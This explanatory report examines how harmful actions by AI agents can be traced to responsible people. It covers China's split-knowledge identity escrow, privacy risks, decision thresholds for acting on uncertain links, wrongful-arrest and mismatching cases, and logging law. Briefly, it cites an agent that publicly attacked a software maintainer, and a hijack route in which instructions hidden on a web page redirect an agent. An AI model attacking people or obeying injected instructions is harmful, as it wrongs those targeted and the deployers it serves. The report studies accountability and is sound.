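If every agent carried one identifier that all platforms could store and compare, the platforms would have little need to encode their records. But they could also use the identifier to track the person behind the agent, and Flanagan described in December 2026 how much this tracking might reveal.

Some people use agents because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. Others may be managing an illness, or looking for new work without telling their current clients. Data brokers already draw conclusions from the websites people visit, but an agent's requests can also reveal what a person wants, what limits they face and which decisions they will delegate. Flanagan contrasts knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they asked their agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and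 gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No company involved needs all of that information, but if the airline, a clinic and a recruitment site each stored the same agent identifier, anyone who combined their records could learn it.

One option is to bind an agent to a legal person without telling services who that person is. Cryptographers call this identity escrow. Someone holds the person's identity and reveals it only under set conditions, and until then services see only a pseudonym. The idea is decades older than AI agents. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a national system in China that applies it to AI agents. They argue that a legal remedy requires a way to trace a harmful action to a legal person, but that companies don't need to be able to trace it themselves.

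All four authors have an interest in the system. Yifan He runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop it and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. The other three work for state bodies that take part in it. The four acknowledge this conflict and discuss the system's weaknesses at length, but outsiders cannot inspect or reproduce the system, so readers have to rely on their description.

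### Two agencies, each with half of the link

He and colleagues call their method split-knowledge binding. The Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, knows a person's identity but not which agents they have. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the state planning agency, knows which agents belong to the same person but not who that person is. A third body, CNNIC, manages China's .cn domain names and issues addresses to agents.

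Suppose that a woman called Chen wants an agent to sell concert tickets for her on an online marketplace. She would register it as follows:

1. Chen opens SIC's application, which redirects her to the ministry's identity service. The ministry verifies who she is, partly by checking her face.
2. The ministry confirms to SIC that she is a real person and supplies a reference number for her, but not her name. Any other organisation that used the service would receive a different number for Chen.
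3. SIC gives Chen a digital identifier. She can use it for later agents without repeating the identity check.
4. Chen installs SIC's connector, a piece of software through which her agent reaches the identity system. The agent has its own pair of keys. SIC registers the public key and issues a signed credential that ties it to Chen's digital identifier, and CNNIC gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.
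5. When the agent calls a marketplace that demands accountability, it uses the credential to produce a fresh proof that a verified person stands behind it. The marketplace checks the proof and keeps it.

| Organisation | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and Chen's legal identity | Her digital identifier and her agents |
| SIC | The reference number, her digital identifier, and her agents' public keys and addresses | Her legal identity |
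| CNNIC | Each agent's address, public key and current location on the network | The reference number and her legal identity |
| Marketplace | The agent's address and the proofs from its calls | The reference number, her digital identifier and her legal identity |

For a company's agent, the state's register of organisations replaces the ministry's identity check. He et al. focus on individuals because companies' identities are mostly public.

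Suppose the agent takes a buyer's money and never sends the tickets. The marketplace's stored proof shows which agent made the sale. A court or law enforcement body then orders SIC to hand over the reference number for that agent, and separately orders the ministry to say whose number it is. SIC never learns Chen's name and the ministry never learns which agent the case concerns, so only the authority that issued both orders can link Chen to the agent.

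A thief who broke into one agency would therefore get either names or agents, but not both. The ministry knows that Chen has registered with SIC, because it created a reference number for that purpose, but it can't tell from this how many agents she has or what they do.

The separation rests on law and policy, which forbid each agency to answer without a valid order. No technical control would block an improper request. He and colleagues say they inherited this design from the ministry's service, which already returned a confirmation and a reference number to organisations that don't need a name. Adding a cryptographic safeguard would have meant rebuilding the national service, which was outside their remit.

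### No sign yet of a launch

公安部's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), the ministry's rules for the national identity service, took effect on 15 July 2025. TechNode's *China rolls out national online ID card platform* (2025) reported over 16 million downloads of the service's app at that time. 羊城晚报's *什么是网号、网证？* (2026), an explainer in a Guangzhou newspaper, describes the main protection as limiting what platforms receive. When a platform must verify someone's identity but doesn't need to keep their identity details, the service gives it only the result of the check. Platforms may not demand those details from people who use the service, unless the law provides otherwise or the person agrees.

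He and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the agent system built on top of it was complete, under internal testing and due for public launch in the third quarter of that year. As of early December, no public report appears to confirm the launch, and no measurements of the system appear to be available.

China did launch several other schemes for identifying agents in 2026, which are easy to confuse with this one:

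- In July, officials issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes alongside a new set of national standards, according to 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a report from the business news outlet Yicai.
- CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud introduced a platform that gives agents a "digital passport" based on domain names, certificates and a transparency log. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) covered the launch in October and mentioned neither SIC nor the police ministry.
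- On 4 November, a forum in Wuzhen saw the release of a platform for registering agents and looking up their identities. This is the closest candidate, but 科技日报's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, does not name the operator or describe any way of hiding a principal.

He and colleagues committed in advance to a list of questions for a later version of their paper, including how many agents people have registered, how much misuse has occurred and how often an authority has traced someone. They set no date, and some answers may appear only as a range, or not at all, because they are government data. They also warn that a low number of traces could mean that the system deters misuse, that it is too new, or that hardly anyone uses it.

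### Which actions leave a record

Revealing the name behind a pseudonym can help a victim only if something connects the harmful action to the agent. He et al. define the accountability surface as the set of agent actions for which an identity system produces a verified record that is tied to a registered agent and that someone keeps. Designers can make this set larger or smaller.

Suppose Chen's agent connects to the marketplace once and makes four calls: to list the tickets, accept an order, request payment and mark the order as sent. It also sends the buyer 30 messages.

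| When the system records | Verified records | What they prove |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | Nothing |
| Once per session | 1 | The agent connected to the marketplace |
| Once per call | 4 | The agent requested the payment and marked the order as sent |
| Once per call and per message | 34 | The agent also wrote each promise to the buyer |

If only the session were recorded, the marketplace's ordinary log would be needed to link the payment request to that session. Recording each call removes that need and also means that a revoked credential stops working at the next call. A system that checked only at the start of a session might let the agent continue until it reconnected.

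Finer records also make it easier to join a marketplace's records of an agent's activity with those of other companies, because each additional proof puts the same verified address on another action. The marketplace itself may learn little new from these proofs, since it already logs what each visitor does. If the agent also signs its messages, anyone who obtains them can prove who sent them.

The Chinese system records each call to a service that demands accountability. He and colleagues had not yet confirmed whether it would also sign individual messages. Other services can accept calls without proof, so a post on an agent's own blog, like the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, might leave no verified record. Sub-agents that use their parent's connector also share its keys, so a record of their actions leads to the right principal but doesn't identify which of them acted.

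The system only partly resolves Flanagan's objection, because an agent has the same public address at every service. Companies that pool their records can build a profile of the agent, and its activity might reveal the name of the person it acts for, even though the identity system doesn't. In Flanagan's example, the airline needs the passenger's name to issue a ticket. If it shared that name and the agent's address with the clinic and the recruitment site, all three would know that the medical condition and job search in their combined records belonged to that passenger.

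People could limit this by using separate agents for separate purposes, since services never see the digital identifier that connects them. But SIC sees it and can combine all of Chen's agents into one profile, and a single order to the ministry would then reveal whose profile it is. He et al. note that giving each agent a different reference number would prevent this, but would make it harder to revoke or trace all of a person's agents together.

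### Whom each arrangement protects against

He and colleagues compare state escrow with two alternatives. In the first, people hold their own credentials and choose what to disclose, as in the European Union's digital identity wallet. In the second, cryptographic threshold escrow, several keyholders each have a share of the power to reveal a name. If revealing a name requires three of five keyholders, two who collude learn nothing.

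| Arrangement | Who can reveal the principal | Whom it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-held credentials | The principal | Platforms, and a state that wants to trace people | A principal who disclosed nothing can stay hidden after a harm |
| State escrow | An authority that compels both agencies | Platforms, and anyone with access to only one agency | A state can compel both agencies |
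| Cryptographic threshold escrow | Any group of keyholders that is large enough | Platforms, and any smaller group of keyholders | The state may appoint all the keyholders |

He and colleagues criticise user-held credentials because they make accountability voluntary. Registration in the Chinese system is also voluntary under present law, and services in either arrangement can turn away agents that don't present a credential. The important difference is that escrow lets an authority find a principal after a harm even if the service never asked them to identify themselves, whereas a service that relies on user-held credentials has to demand everyone's name beforehand or go without it.

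The European wallet may also protect people from the state less well than it is meant to. EU law forbids a credential's issuer from tracking how people use it unless they give permission. But He and colleagues point out that in the current design, a credential carries the same signature from its issuer every time its holder presents it. An issuer that obtained a website's records could recognise the signature and work out who had visited.

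They concede that threshold escrow resists abuse better than their own system, because an improper trace is impossible unless enough keyholders cooperate. But it is harder to run, because several institutions would have to manage, replace and recover keys on a national scale. A legitimate trace would also fail if too few keyholders were available. The state would probably appoint the keyholders, so their independence would depend on institutions rather than mathematics. Threshold escrow would add the most protection if the government could not remove or instruct some of the keyholders.

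He and colleagues favour escrow when companies pose the greater threat to the principal, and user-held credentials when the state does. Escrow is also easier to justify when an agent's actions have serious legal consequences. But if the courts cannot credibly restrain the authority that does the tracing, they advise "do not deploy escrow here", however great the threat from companies.

### When one state controls both agencies

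The most serious objection to the Chinese system is that both agencies belong to one state, which can compel them to cooperate. He and colleagues accept this and add that nothing technical would prevent bulk tracing if the law allowed it. They write that, on a critical reading, the design provides "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface".

They reply in part that no major jurisdiction permits fully anonymous financial or contractual activity online at scale, so a national system will include some way to trace people, and the question is how to constrain it. They also argue that getting two separate orders takes more effort than getting one and leaves records at two agencies.

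Those records are a weak safeguard. Each agency may log its own step, but no one can currently combine the logs to see a complete trace, because that would require access to both halves of the link. Neither agency would tell Chen that someone had traced her. The agencies may also be less separate than they seem in criminal cases, because if the police are investigating, the second order goes to their own ministry.

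He and colleagues suggest three safeguards that the system does not currently have: an independent oversight body that could demand both logs, regular reviews of who may order a trace, and published totals. They say the design is defensible only where the tracing authority is credibly constrained, but they decline to judge whether China meets this condition because they consider that a legal question beyond their expertise. Lemos (2025), in *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns*, reported that privacy and digital rights activists saw the underlying identity service as increasing government control.

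Security researchers have made a broader case against giving authorities special access to protected data. *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 report by Abelson and colleagues, argued that such access creates a valuable target for attackers, makes systems dangerously complex and sets a precedent for more of the same. According to He and colleagues, splitting the data between two agencies answers the argument about targets and partly answers the one about complexity, though they admit that it does nothing about precedent.

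The state also gains the power to switch agents off. SIC can revoke the credentials of all of one person's agents without knowing who the person is. Its procedures allow this only when an authorised government agency formally requests it, but again no technical barrier prevents revocation without such a request. He and colleagues do not specify which agencies qualify or how someone could appeal.

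### Front people and victims abroad

Someone who plans to misuse an agent can pay or coerce a front person to register it. Every check would succeed, and a trace would lead to the front person. He et al. expect a black market in verified identities, because every earlier system of real-name registration has produced one. Their design makes the problem worse in one respect, since a front person who passes the identity check once can register any number of agents. Checking identity again for each agent would make registration harder for front people, but also for honest users.

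They reply that the system reliably finds the registered principal, and that finding the person responsible may then take an ordinary investigation. A front person at least gives investigators somebody to question, which Shambaugh did not have in the case of MJ Rathbun.

Hiding the principal also makes it harder for platforms to protect themselves. A marketplace can ban Chen's agent but not Chen, who can register a new agent with a clean reputation. Revocation through SIC partly solves this, but the marketplace cannot order it.

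Victims also cannot find out for themselves who harmed them. He and colleagues argue that privacy requires this, because any method that let a victim unmask a principal would also be available to companies that wanted to exploit people's data. The victim has to persuade an authority to open a case, which may be impossible if the harm was lawful. Shambaugh eventually concluded that the attack on him was not libellous, so even if the agent had carried an escrowed identity, it might have stayed sealed.

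A victim in another country faces a further obstacle, because countries have not yet agreed to recognise each other's agent identities or trace them on request. He et al. compare such an identity to a national ID card, which is not valid abroad as a travel document. They argue that a country with strong legal protections should refuse tracing requests from countries without them unless the requests meet its own standards, and they predict that the agent economy will split between these two groups of countries. Such refusals would protect principals from foreign governments, but would not help a foreign buyer cheated by Chen's agent unless the Chinese authorities chose to take up the case.

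## How sure an attribution must be before someone is held to account

A subpoena, a provider's search or an order to reveal who is behind a pseudonym may produce a name, but that name could be wrong. Whoever receives it has to decide whether it is reliable enough to justify slowing down an account, freezing money, suing or making an arrest. The system that He and colleagues describe is based on the argument that victims of an agent cannot get a legal remedy without such a name.

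### Whether a remedy needs a named person

The argument covers agent actions with legal consequences, such as fraud, breach of contract and harm that a court would compensate. It has five steps:

1. A legal remedy requires someone whom the law can hold responsible.
2. Visibility does not supply that person. A platform could record everything an anonymous agent does, and the victim would still have nobody to sue.
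3. Reputation does not supply one either. A bad record warns other people and may deter misconduct, but it does not repay the victim.
4. Prevention always lets some harms through, and those are the ones that need a remedy.
5. Therefore only a reliable path from the action to a definite legal person, open only through due process, can provide a remedy.

He and colleagues consider visibility, reputation and prevention useful complements. Steps 2 to 4 are hard to dispute, but the conclusion also depends on step 1, and the law already has some remedies that do not require a named wrongdoer.

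Strict liability makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault, but the victim still has to identify a defendant. A legislature can choose a defendant who is easy to find. If model providers were strictly liable for harm done by agents running on their models, a victim would only have to show which model was involved. Providers are not generally strictly liable in this way today, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

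Insurance and compensation funds are exceptions. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by a levy on insurers, compensates people injured by drivers who can't be traced. A similar fund for agents would need someone to pay into it. Claimants would also have to show that an agent caused the harm, which was disputed in the MJ Rathbun case.

Courts can also act against a website or an asset without knowing who controls it. They can order internet companies to block a site, and English courts have frozen cryptocurrency held by "persons unknown".

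| Remedy | Whom or what the victim must identify | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Damages from the deployer | The deployer | The deployer may have no money |
| Damages from the model provider, under strict liability | The provider | The deployer may have little reason to be careful |
| Insurance or a compensation fund | Nobody | The wrongdoer pays nothing |
| Blocking order | A website or account | It does not repair harm already done |
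| Freezing order | An asset | The money may already have moved |

The thesis therefore holds for punishing wrongdoers and making them pay, but not for all legal remedies.

### A definite person and a probable link

He and colleagues say that the path must lead to a specific principal "rather than a probabilistic match". But civil courts in England and the United States usually decide on the balance of probabilities, so a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. A judge who is only 80% sure can still order one named person to pay the full amount.

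Their own system also relies on probabilities, because a thief could have used an agent's key and because only conventional evidence can connect an agent to harms the system does not record.

The demand makes more sense if it means that the search must identify one person rather than a list, because a victim can't tell whom to sue if 200 candidate sessions remain.

There is also reason to distrust a probability based only on how many agents each company runs. Suppose any of 1,000 identical agents could have sent a fraudulent invoice, and one company runs 600 of them. The chance that one of the company's agents sent it is 60%. If that were enough to hold the company liable, it would lose every such case, including the 40% in which someone else's agent was responsible. Legal scholars have long debated such examples. Courts generally want evidence about the particular event, such as a log entry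 that places one of the company's agents on the victim's website when the invoice was sent.

### When to act on a link

How probable a link has to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the link is correct, *F* the cost of acting on a false link, and *M* the cost of failing to act on a true one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it does damage only if the link is false. Not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when

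(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

The threshold depends only on how bad it is to hold an innocent person to account relative to letting a guilty one escape. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the civil standard. The old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%.

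Suppose a website is deciding whether to throttle an account, which would slow down its requests. An innocent customer would be briefly inconvenienced (*F* = 1), but a harmful agent left at full speed could do a lot of damage (*M* = 9), so the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. If a payment company is instead deciding whether to freeze a customer's funds, an innocent business might miss its payroll (*F* = 9), while the company could probably recover most of the loss from a missed fraud by other means (*M* = 1), so the threshold is 9/10, or 90%.

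The table applies both thresholds to three links from the invented example used earlier to explain record linkage.

| Probability that the link is correct | Throttling: cost of acting / not acting | Freezing: cost of acting / not acting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (three fields agree, a million sessions) | 0.88 / 1.08 | 7.92 / 0.12 | Throttle only |
| 69% (four fields agree, 100 million sessions) | 0.31 / 6.21 | 2.79 / 0.69 | Throttle only |
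| 96% (four fields agree, 10 million sessions) | 0.04 / 8.64 | 0.36 / 0.96 | Throttle and freeze |

If each candidate account has a 12% probability of being the right one, most of the accounts that the website throttles will be innocent. There are about six false candidates for each harmful post, so throttling all the candidates does about 6 units of harm. It also has an 84% chance of preventing a loss of 9 units, which makes it just worthwhile. If a canary search leaves 200 false candidates and has a 79% chance of including the right one, each candidate has a probability of only about 0.4%, and even throttling is unjustified.

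The rule depends on accurate estimates of probability and harm. In the earlier example, the estimated probability of a link fell from 99.6% to 36% once the calculation allowed for agents that resemble one another. Only the first figure would justify freezing someone's money. Estimates of harm are also open to bias, because a missed link usually harms the company making the estimates, while a false one harms its customer. It would be safer to set the thresholds in advance and give someone outside the company a say in them.

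A company can also lower the threshold by making its mistakes easier to undo. If a quick review reduced the harm of a wrongful freeze from 9 to 2, the threshold would fall from 90% to 67%. The rule doesn't account for the option of waiting for more evidence.

### An arrest five days too early

In December 2017 Britain's National Crime Agency received a report, originally from Microsoft, that a OneDrive account had uploaded an indecent image of a child. The report gave the time of the upload and the IP address (the internet connection's network address). The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2025), which hears complaints about the use of surveillance powers, describes the events that followed.

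Greater Manchester Police asked who had been using the address, and the internet company PlusNet named a man whom the Tribunal calls NYP. In February 2018 the police also asked who owned the OneDrive account, to corroborate the link. They arrested NYP and seized his devices on 20 April, before they had an answer. Five days later they received a reply that identified someone else as the account's owner.

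This second man, Person X, lived near NYP and was also a PlusNet customer, but the police found no connection between them. They arrested him too but found nothing incriminating on his devices. He agreed that the account was his but said he had stopped using it in December 2017. The account's login history might have settled the matter, but Microsoft kept such data for only 90 days. The police dropped the case against NYP in July. The Tribunal treats him as entirely innocent and says the arrest and investigation had a considerable and lasting effect on him and disrupted his family life.

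Nobody has established what went wrong. PlusNet could give the same address to another customer as soon as the first one disconnected, so identifying the right customer depended on the time of the upload. Microsoft's report gave the date in American order as 7/12/2017, meaning 12 July, which a British reader could take as 7 December. The police later checked about six months of records in case someone had confused the two dates. PlusNet had once briefly assigned the address to Person X's building, but not at the time of the upload. BT, which owns PlusNet, repeated its searches and got the same results, and Microsoft saw no reason to doubt its report, so the contradiction between the companies' records remained.

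Although the police could not have known that the answer would come five days later, they had already recognised that the link needed corroboration, and an arrest on such a charge has a very high *F*.

#### Checking the same database twice

A second check is useful only if it could give a different answer. The 2016 report of the UK's Interception of Communications Commissioner describes a police force that looked up the same IP address twice, for two separate criminal acts, to reduce the risk of error. Both results gave the same customer and address, because someone had entered the wrong house number when setting up the account. The force noticed that the details differed from the electoral roll and other databases, but officers still searched the house and arrested its owner at work.

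The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) reported a similar fault in 2017. An internet company's records contained mismatched addresses, which affected two unrelated investigations. In one, the police could not connect the named customer to the address at all, and in the other the connection was more than ten years old. They carried out searches in both cases and arrested one occupant. In its report for 2018, IPCO describes officers investigating defamatory social media posts who misread the data they received. They searched an innocent family's home and seized all of the family's internet devices.

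According to The Independent, IPCO found 24 serious errors in 2017. In 11 of these cases, police interviewed or arrested a total of 19 innocent people. Many of the mistakes began with an incorrect phone number or IP address, sometimes wrong by a single digit. The Bingham Centre's *serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers* explains that one reason for classifying an error as serious is that an authority has already acted on wrong data and harmed someone. The total omits false links that nobody noticed and all correct links, so it does not give an error rate.

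### Matching people to a list of terrorists

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit in Dublin, California, and the dealership wrongly told him that he was on the government's "terrorist list". The credit agency TransUnion used software to compare customers' first and last names with a list of people with whom US companies may not do business, and marked potential matches on their credit reports. The name on the list was similar to his but not identical.

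Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. A jury awarded them $60 million, or about $7,300 each, and an appeal court reduced the total to $40 million. The Supreme Court then overturned the award, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). The Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had given to other businesses had suffered a concrete harm and could sue. The other 6,332 had no standing to claim damages for the false information in their files.

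If companies shared a database of suspected agent deployers, it could falsely link an innocent customer to an agent for years. In the United States, that customer might be unable to sue for damages until someone received the false link or acted on it.

### Matching voters across states

The Interstate Crosscheck Program compared voter registrations from different US states by first name, last name and date of birth. In 2013 it reported 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (*One Person, One Vote*, 2020) obtained the list of 100,140 pairs that Crosscheck had sent to Iowa before the 2012 election. For 34,900 of these pairs, both states had the last four digits of the voter's social security number. Two different people would share those digits only once in 10,000 cases, so comparing the digits is a fairly reliable way to tell whether both registrations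 belonged to the same person.

| Use of the two registrations in 2012 | Same digits (one person) | Different digits (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both used to vote | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the older one used | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the newer one used, or the order unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither used | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| Total | 25,987 | 8,913 |

About 74% of the links were correct. But among the linked pairs in which both registrations had been used to vote, which looked like fraud, only 7 of 1,483 (about 0.5%) were correct. This is because two different people with the same name and birthday often both vote, while one person with two registrations almost never votes twice.

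Suppose a ticket seller allows one purchase per customer and links agent accounts that seem to belong to one deployer. If few deployers break the rule, many of the linked pairs that bought two tickets could be unrelated customers who each bought one, even if most of the seller's links are correct. The seller would need to measure its accuracy among the accounts it is about to punish, not among all linked accounts.

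Indiana told its local officials to cancel the older of two registrations when the names and dates of birth matched. Even among pairs whose digits confirmed that both registrations belonged to one person, this would have blocked 2,542 apparently legitimate votes to prevent seven double votes, a ratio of about 363 to one. Under the decision rule, that is justified only if a double vote is more than 363 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one. Without checking the digits, officials would also have cancelled registrations belonging to different people, and the ratio would have been about 814 to one. Goel and colleagues caution that these pairs are not a random sample, but add that even if double voting were five to ten times as common, the policy would still block many more legitimate votes than double votes.

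### What makes a log good evidence

Hashes and receipts can show that nobody has altered a log entry, but not that the entry was correct when it was made. Goel and colleagues give the example of Charles Jeter, a North Carolina state representative who seemed to have voted in two states in 2004. Both registrations were his and nobody had tampered with the record, but he had not voted in South Carolina. His mother had signed the poll book there beside his name instead of her own, because of a poll manager's mistake.

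Even a low rate of recording errors is serious when real offences are rare. From a national voter file, Goel and colleagues estimated that there were about 33,000 double votes in 2012, or one in 4,000 votes. They calculated that nearly all of these could be explained if poll workers and clerks had wrongly recorded a vote for 1.3% of registrations. When they checked a sample of Philadelphia's 2010 poll books, about 1% of the registrations not used to vote had been electronically recorded as used. A log of agent actions would need an error rate far below the rate of the misconduct it is meant to prove.

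The times in a log need as much care as its contents. If a website's clock is five minutes fast, and a hosting company reassigns an address within those five minutes, a perfect match on address and time will identify the wrong customer. Whoever keeps the log should therefore know how accurate its clock is, and each entry should state its time zone and use an unambiguous date format. Copying can also introduce errors. In another British case, police arrested an innocent person after someone ran an IP address and a date together, so that an address ending in 15 on 19 April became one ending in 151 on 9 April.

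A log kept by the accused or the accuser is easy to doubt because each has a stake in the outcome. The best evidence comes from two organisations that have no such stake and whose mistakes would have different causes.

The accused also needs a way to challenge the link. That means seeing the original entries from both logs, how the investigator compared them, how many other sessions were candidates, and how often the method has been wrong. The accused should be able to present records too, such as a log showing that the agent was switched off at the time.

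How quickly a case is decided also matters. NYP brought his case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal in September 2019, and the Tribunal's judgment is dated June 2025, more than seven years after his arrest. A business with frozen funds could fail long before a process like that finished.

### Who has to keep logs, and for how long

The EU's AI Act sets the most specific logging duties for AI systems, but only for those it classes as high-risk, such as systems used for hiring or credit scoring.

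| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. None of these duties applies yet. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the main starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) still gave the original date in April 2026.

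Much of the evidence needed for attribution will fall outside the EU AI Act's logging rules. A "provider" in Article 19 is the company that supplies the high-risk system, which may not be the company that hosts the underlying model and logs its calls. The duties that Kurtz and Krawiecka list for general-purpose models concern technical documentation, copyright and training data. A website that an agent attacks is neither a provider nor a deployer, so these articles don't require it to keep its own log. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. An agent that contributes code to volunteer projects, like MJ Rathbun, would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

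Article 12 does not require a log to name the agent instance. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, it requires logs to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A similar list for agents could include the instance, the account and the source of each instruction.

Elsewhere, the available powers mostly apply to communications companies. The UK government can order them to keep connection records for up to 12 months. US investigators can require a company to preserve records it already has for 90 days, and can extend that period once, but a private victim has no such power.

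Keeping logs for six months would not always be enough. In NYP's case, the police asked Microsoft for the login history on 30 April 2018. If the upload took place on 7 December, a six-month log would still have contained it, but if it took place on 12 July, the entry would have been gone by mid-January. Keeping logs longer would help investigators but leave more private data for thieves to steal. One compromise is to delete most logs on schedule but preserve the relevant ones as soon as someone reports a harm.

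### The right name and the wrong culprit

He and colleagues point out that a principal may be identified with certainty and still not be the one responsible. An investigator may correctly trace an action to an agent and its deployer, then find that someone else had hijacked the agent with instructions hidden on a web page.

The deployer's or model provider's log may show whether an agent was hijacked by instructions hidden in a web page. If those instructions appear in the model's input just before the harmful action, hijacking is a plausible explanation. But a dishonest deployer could have planted the page as an excuse, so the investigator also has to find out who controlled it. Even an honest deployer may be partly to blame. Letting an agent read any web page and spend money without approval is an obvious risk, and a court might call it negligent. Under strict liability, the deployer might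 have to compensate the victim and then try to recover the money from the hijacker.

For He and colleagues, registering an agent is the point at which a person knowingly accepts accountability for it. This fits a front person who registers an agent for a fee, though they may have no money to pay damages, but not someone who acted under threat or whose identity was stolen.

These possibilities lower the probability that should be used in the decision rule. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure that a certain agent took a victim's money, 95% sure that the account holder was running the agent if it did, and 95% sure that the account holder was behind the theft if both of those are true. The probability that all three are true is about 86%, which is below the 90% threshold for freezing the account holder's funds, even though each individual probability is above it.

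Suspending the agent requires only the first of those conclusions. Suspension stops the harm whether the deployer is guilty, careless or another victim, so a platform can reasonably do it while the investigation continues.

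## Identifiers and record linkage compared

An investigator can treat an agent identifier as one more field to compare, alongside time, network region and text. Unrelated records almost never share a long random identifier by chance, so a match on one normally outweighs all the other evidence. But an agent may have no identifier, or one that is shared, stolen or registered to the wrong party.

When agents share an identifier, sessions from different agents can again match by coincidence. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), AgentCore, an Amazon service for running agents, signs their web requests with a single key of its own, although Amazon plans separate keys for customers. If agents using such a key account for 1% of the sessions being compared, the signature has a *u* of 0.01 and adds at most 6.6 units of weight, less than agreement on time added in the earlier example.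 Among a million sessions, 10,000 would share the key.

Theft is harder to measure than coincidental false links. A stolen key produces valid signatures, so counting sessions doesn't show how many identifiers have been stolen. Coincidental false links also tend to involve different customers, whereas one stolen key can cause everything the thief does to be attributed to the same innocent deployer. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key immediately. The owner can remove it from the published list, but each website may keep accepting it until it next refreshes its copy.

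Even an identifier that points to the right deployer does not prove that an agent acted. Xu and Li (2026) note in *Proof-of-Agentness* that an ordinary script can use an agent's credentials. This makes little difference to a victim who wants compensation from the deployer, but mistaking a script for an agent could lead to the recall of a model that had nothing to do with the harm.

| | Identifiers | Record linkage |
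|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Agents that carry one, on services that store it | Any action that left enough evidence in both logs |
| False links | Stolen, shared or wrongly registered identifiers | Coincidence, especially among agents built on the same product |
| Missed links | The agent had no identifier, or the service did not keep it | Weak evidence, deleted logs, or a request to the wrong provider |
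| Privacy | Makes every identified agent easier to track | Exposes the customers whose records investigators examine |
| Cost | Mostly in advance, for everyone | Mostly per investigation |
| Cooperation | From deployers and services, before any harm | From services and providers, after the harm |

Identifiers cost less than record linkage if harmful incidents become common. Issuing and storing them costs about the same whether investigators later look up ten actions or ten thousand, while record linkage needs a new search and review for each case. Record linkage is better when incidents are rare, or when the agents that cause them would never have carried an identifier.

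### Using both methods

Investigators can look up the identifier when a harmful action has one and use record linkage when it does not. Four quantities determine how well this works:

- *c* is the share of harmful actions that carry an identifier.
- *b* is the share of those identifiers that point to the wrong party.
- *r* is the share of the remaining harmful actions that investigators link correctly.
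- *p* is the precision of their links.

As shares of all harmful actions, the attributions are then:

correct = *c*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *c*)*r*

wrong = *cb* + (1 − *c*)*r*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If a proportion *p* of links are correct, investigators make (1 − *p*)/*p* false links for each correct one. For example, if *p* is 90%, they make one false link for every nine correct ones.

The table uses invented values of 1% for *b*, 80% for *r* and 90% for *p*, and assumes that each action receives at most one attribution.

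| Result for 1,000 harmful actions | *c* = 60% | *c* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, from an identifier | 594 | 99 |
| Correct, from record linkage | 320 | 720 |
| Wrong, from an identifier | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong, from record linkage | 36 | 80 |
| No attribution | 44 | 100 |
| Total correct | 91.4% | 81.9% |
| Total wrong | 4.2% | 8.1% |

Raising coverage from 10% to 60% roughly halves the wrong attributions if *b* is low. With these values of *r* and *p*, record linkage wrongly attributes 8.9% of the actions it handles, so identifiers reduce wrong attributions only if *b* is below 8.9%.

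The value of *b* could be much higher for harmful actions than for ordinary ones, because people steal identifiers to misuse them. Suppose agents make a million identified requests, of which 100 use a stolen key. If 50 of those 100 are harmful, and the other 999,900 include 100 harmful ones, then a third of the identifiers on harmful requests point to the wrong party. With *b* at one third and *c* at 60%, correct attributions fall to 72% and wrong ones rise to 24%. Record linkage alone would do better, with 80% correct and 9% wrong.

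This assumes investigators accept every identifier without checking it. They can catch many stolen keys if they also compare the time, the network region and the provider's log.

### Coverage of traffic and coverage of harm

Companies usually report the share of all agent traffic that carries an identifier, but the calculation depends on the share of harmful actions that carry one, which can be very different. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports that two companies' agents made most of the agent requests HUMAN Security observed in one month. Most of the requests went to product and search pages rather than to checkout, and an agent that only looks at products is unlikely to harm anyone.

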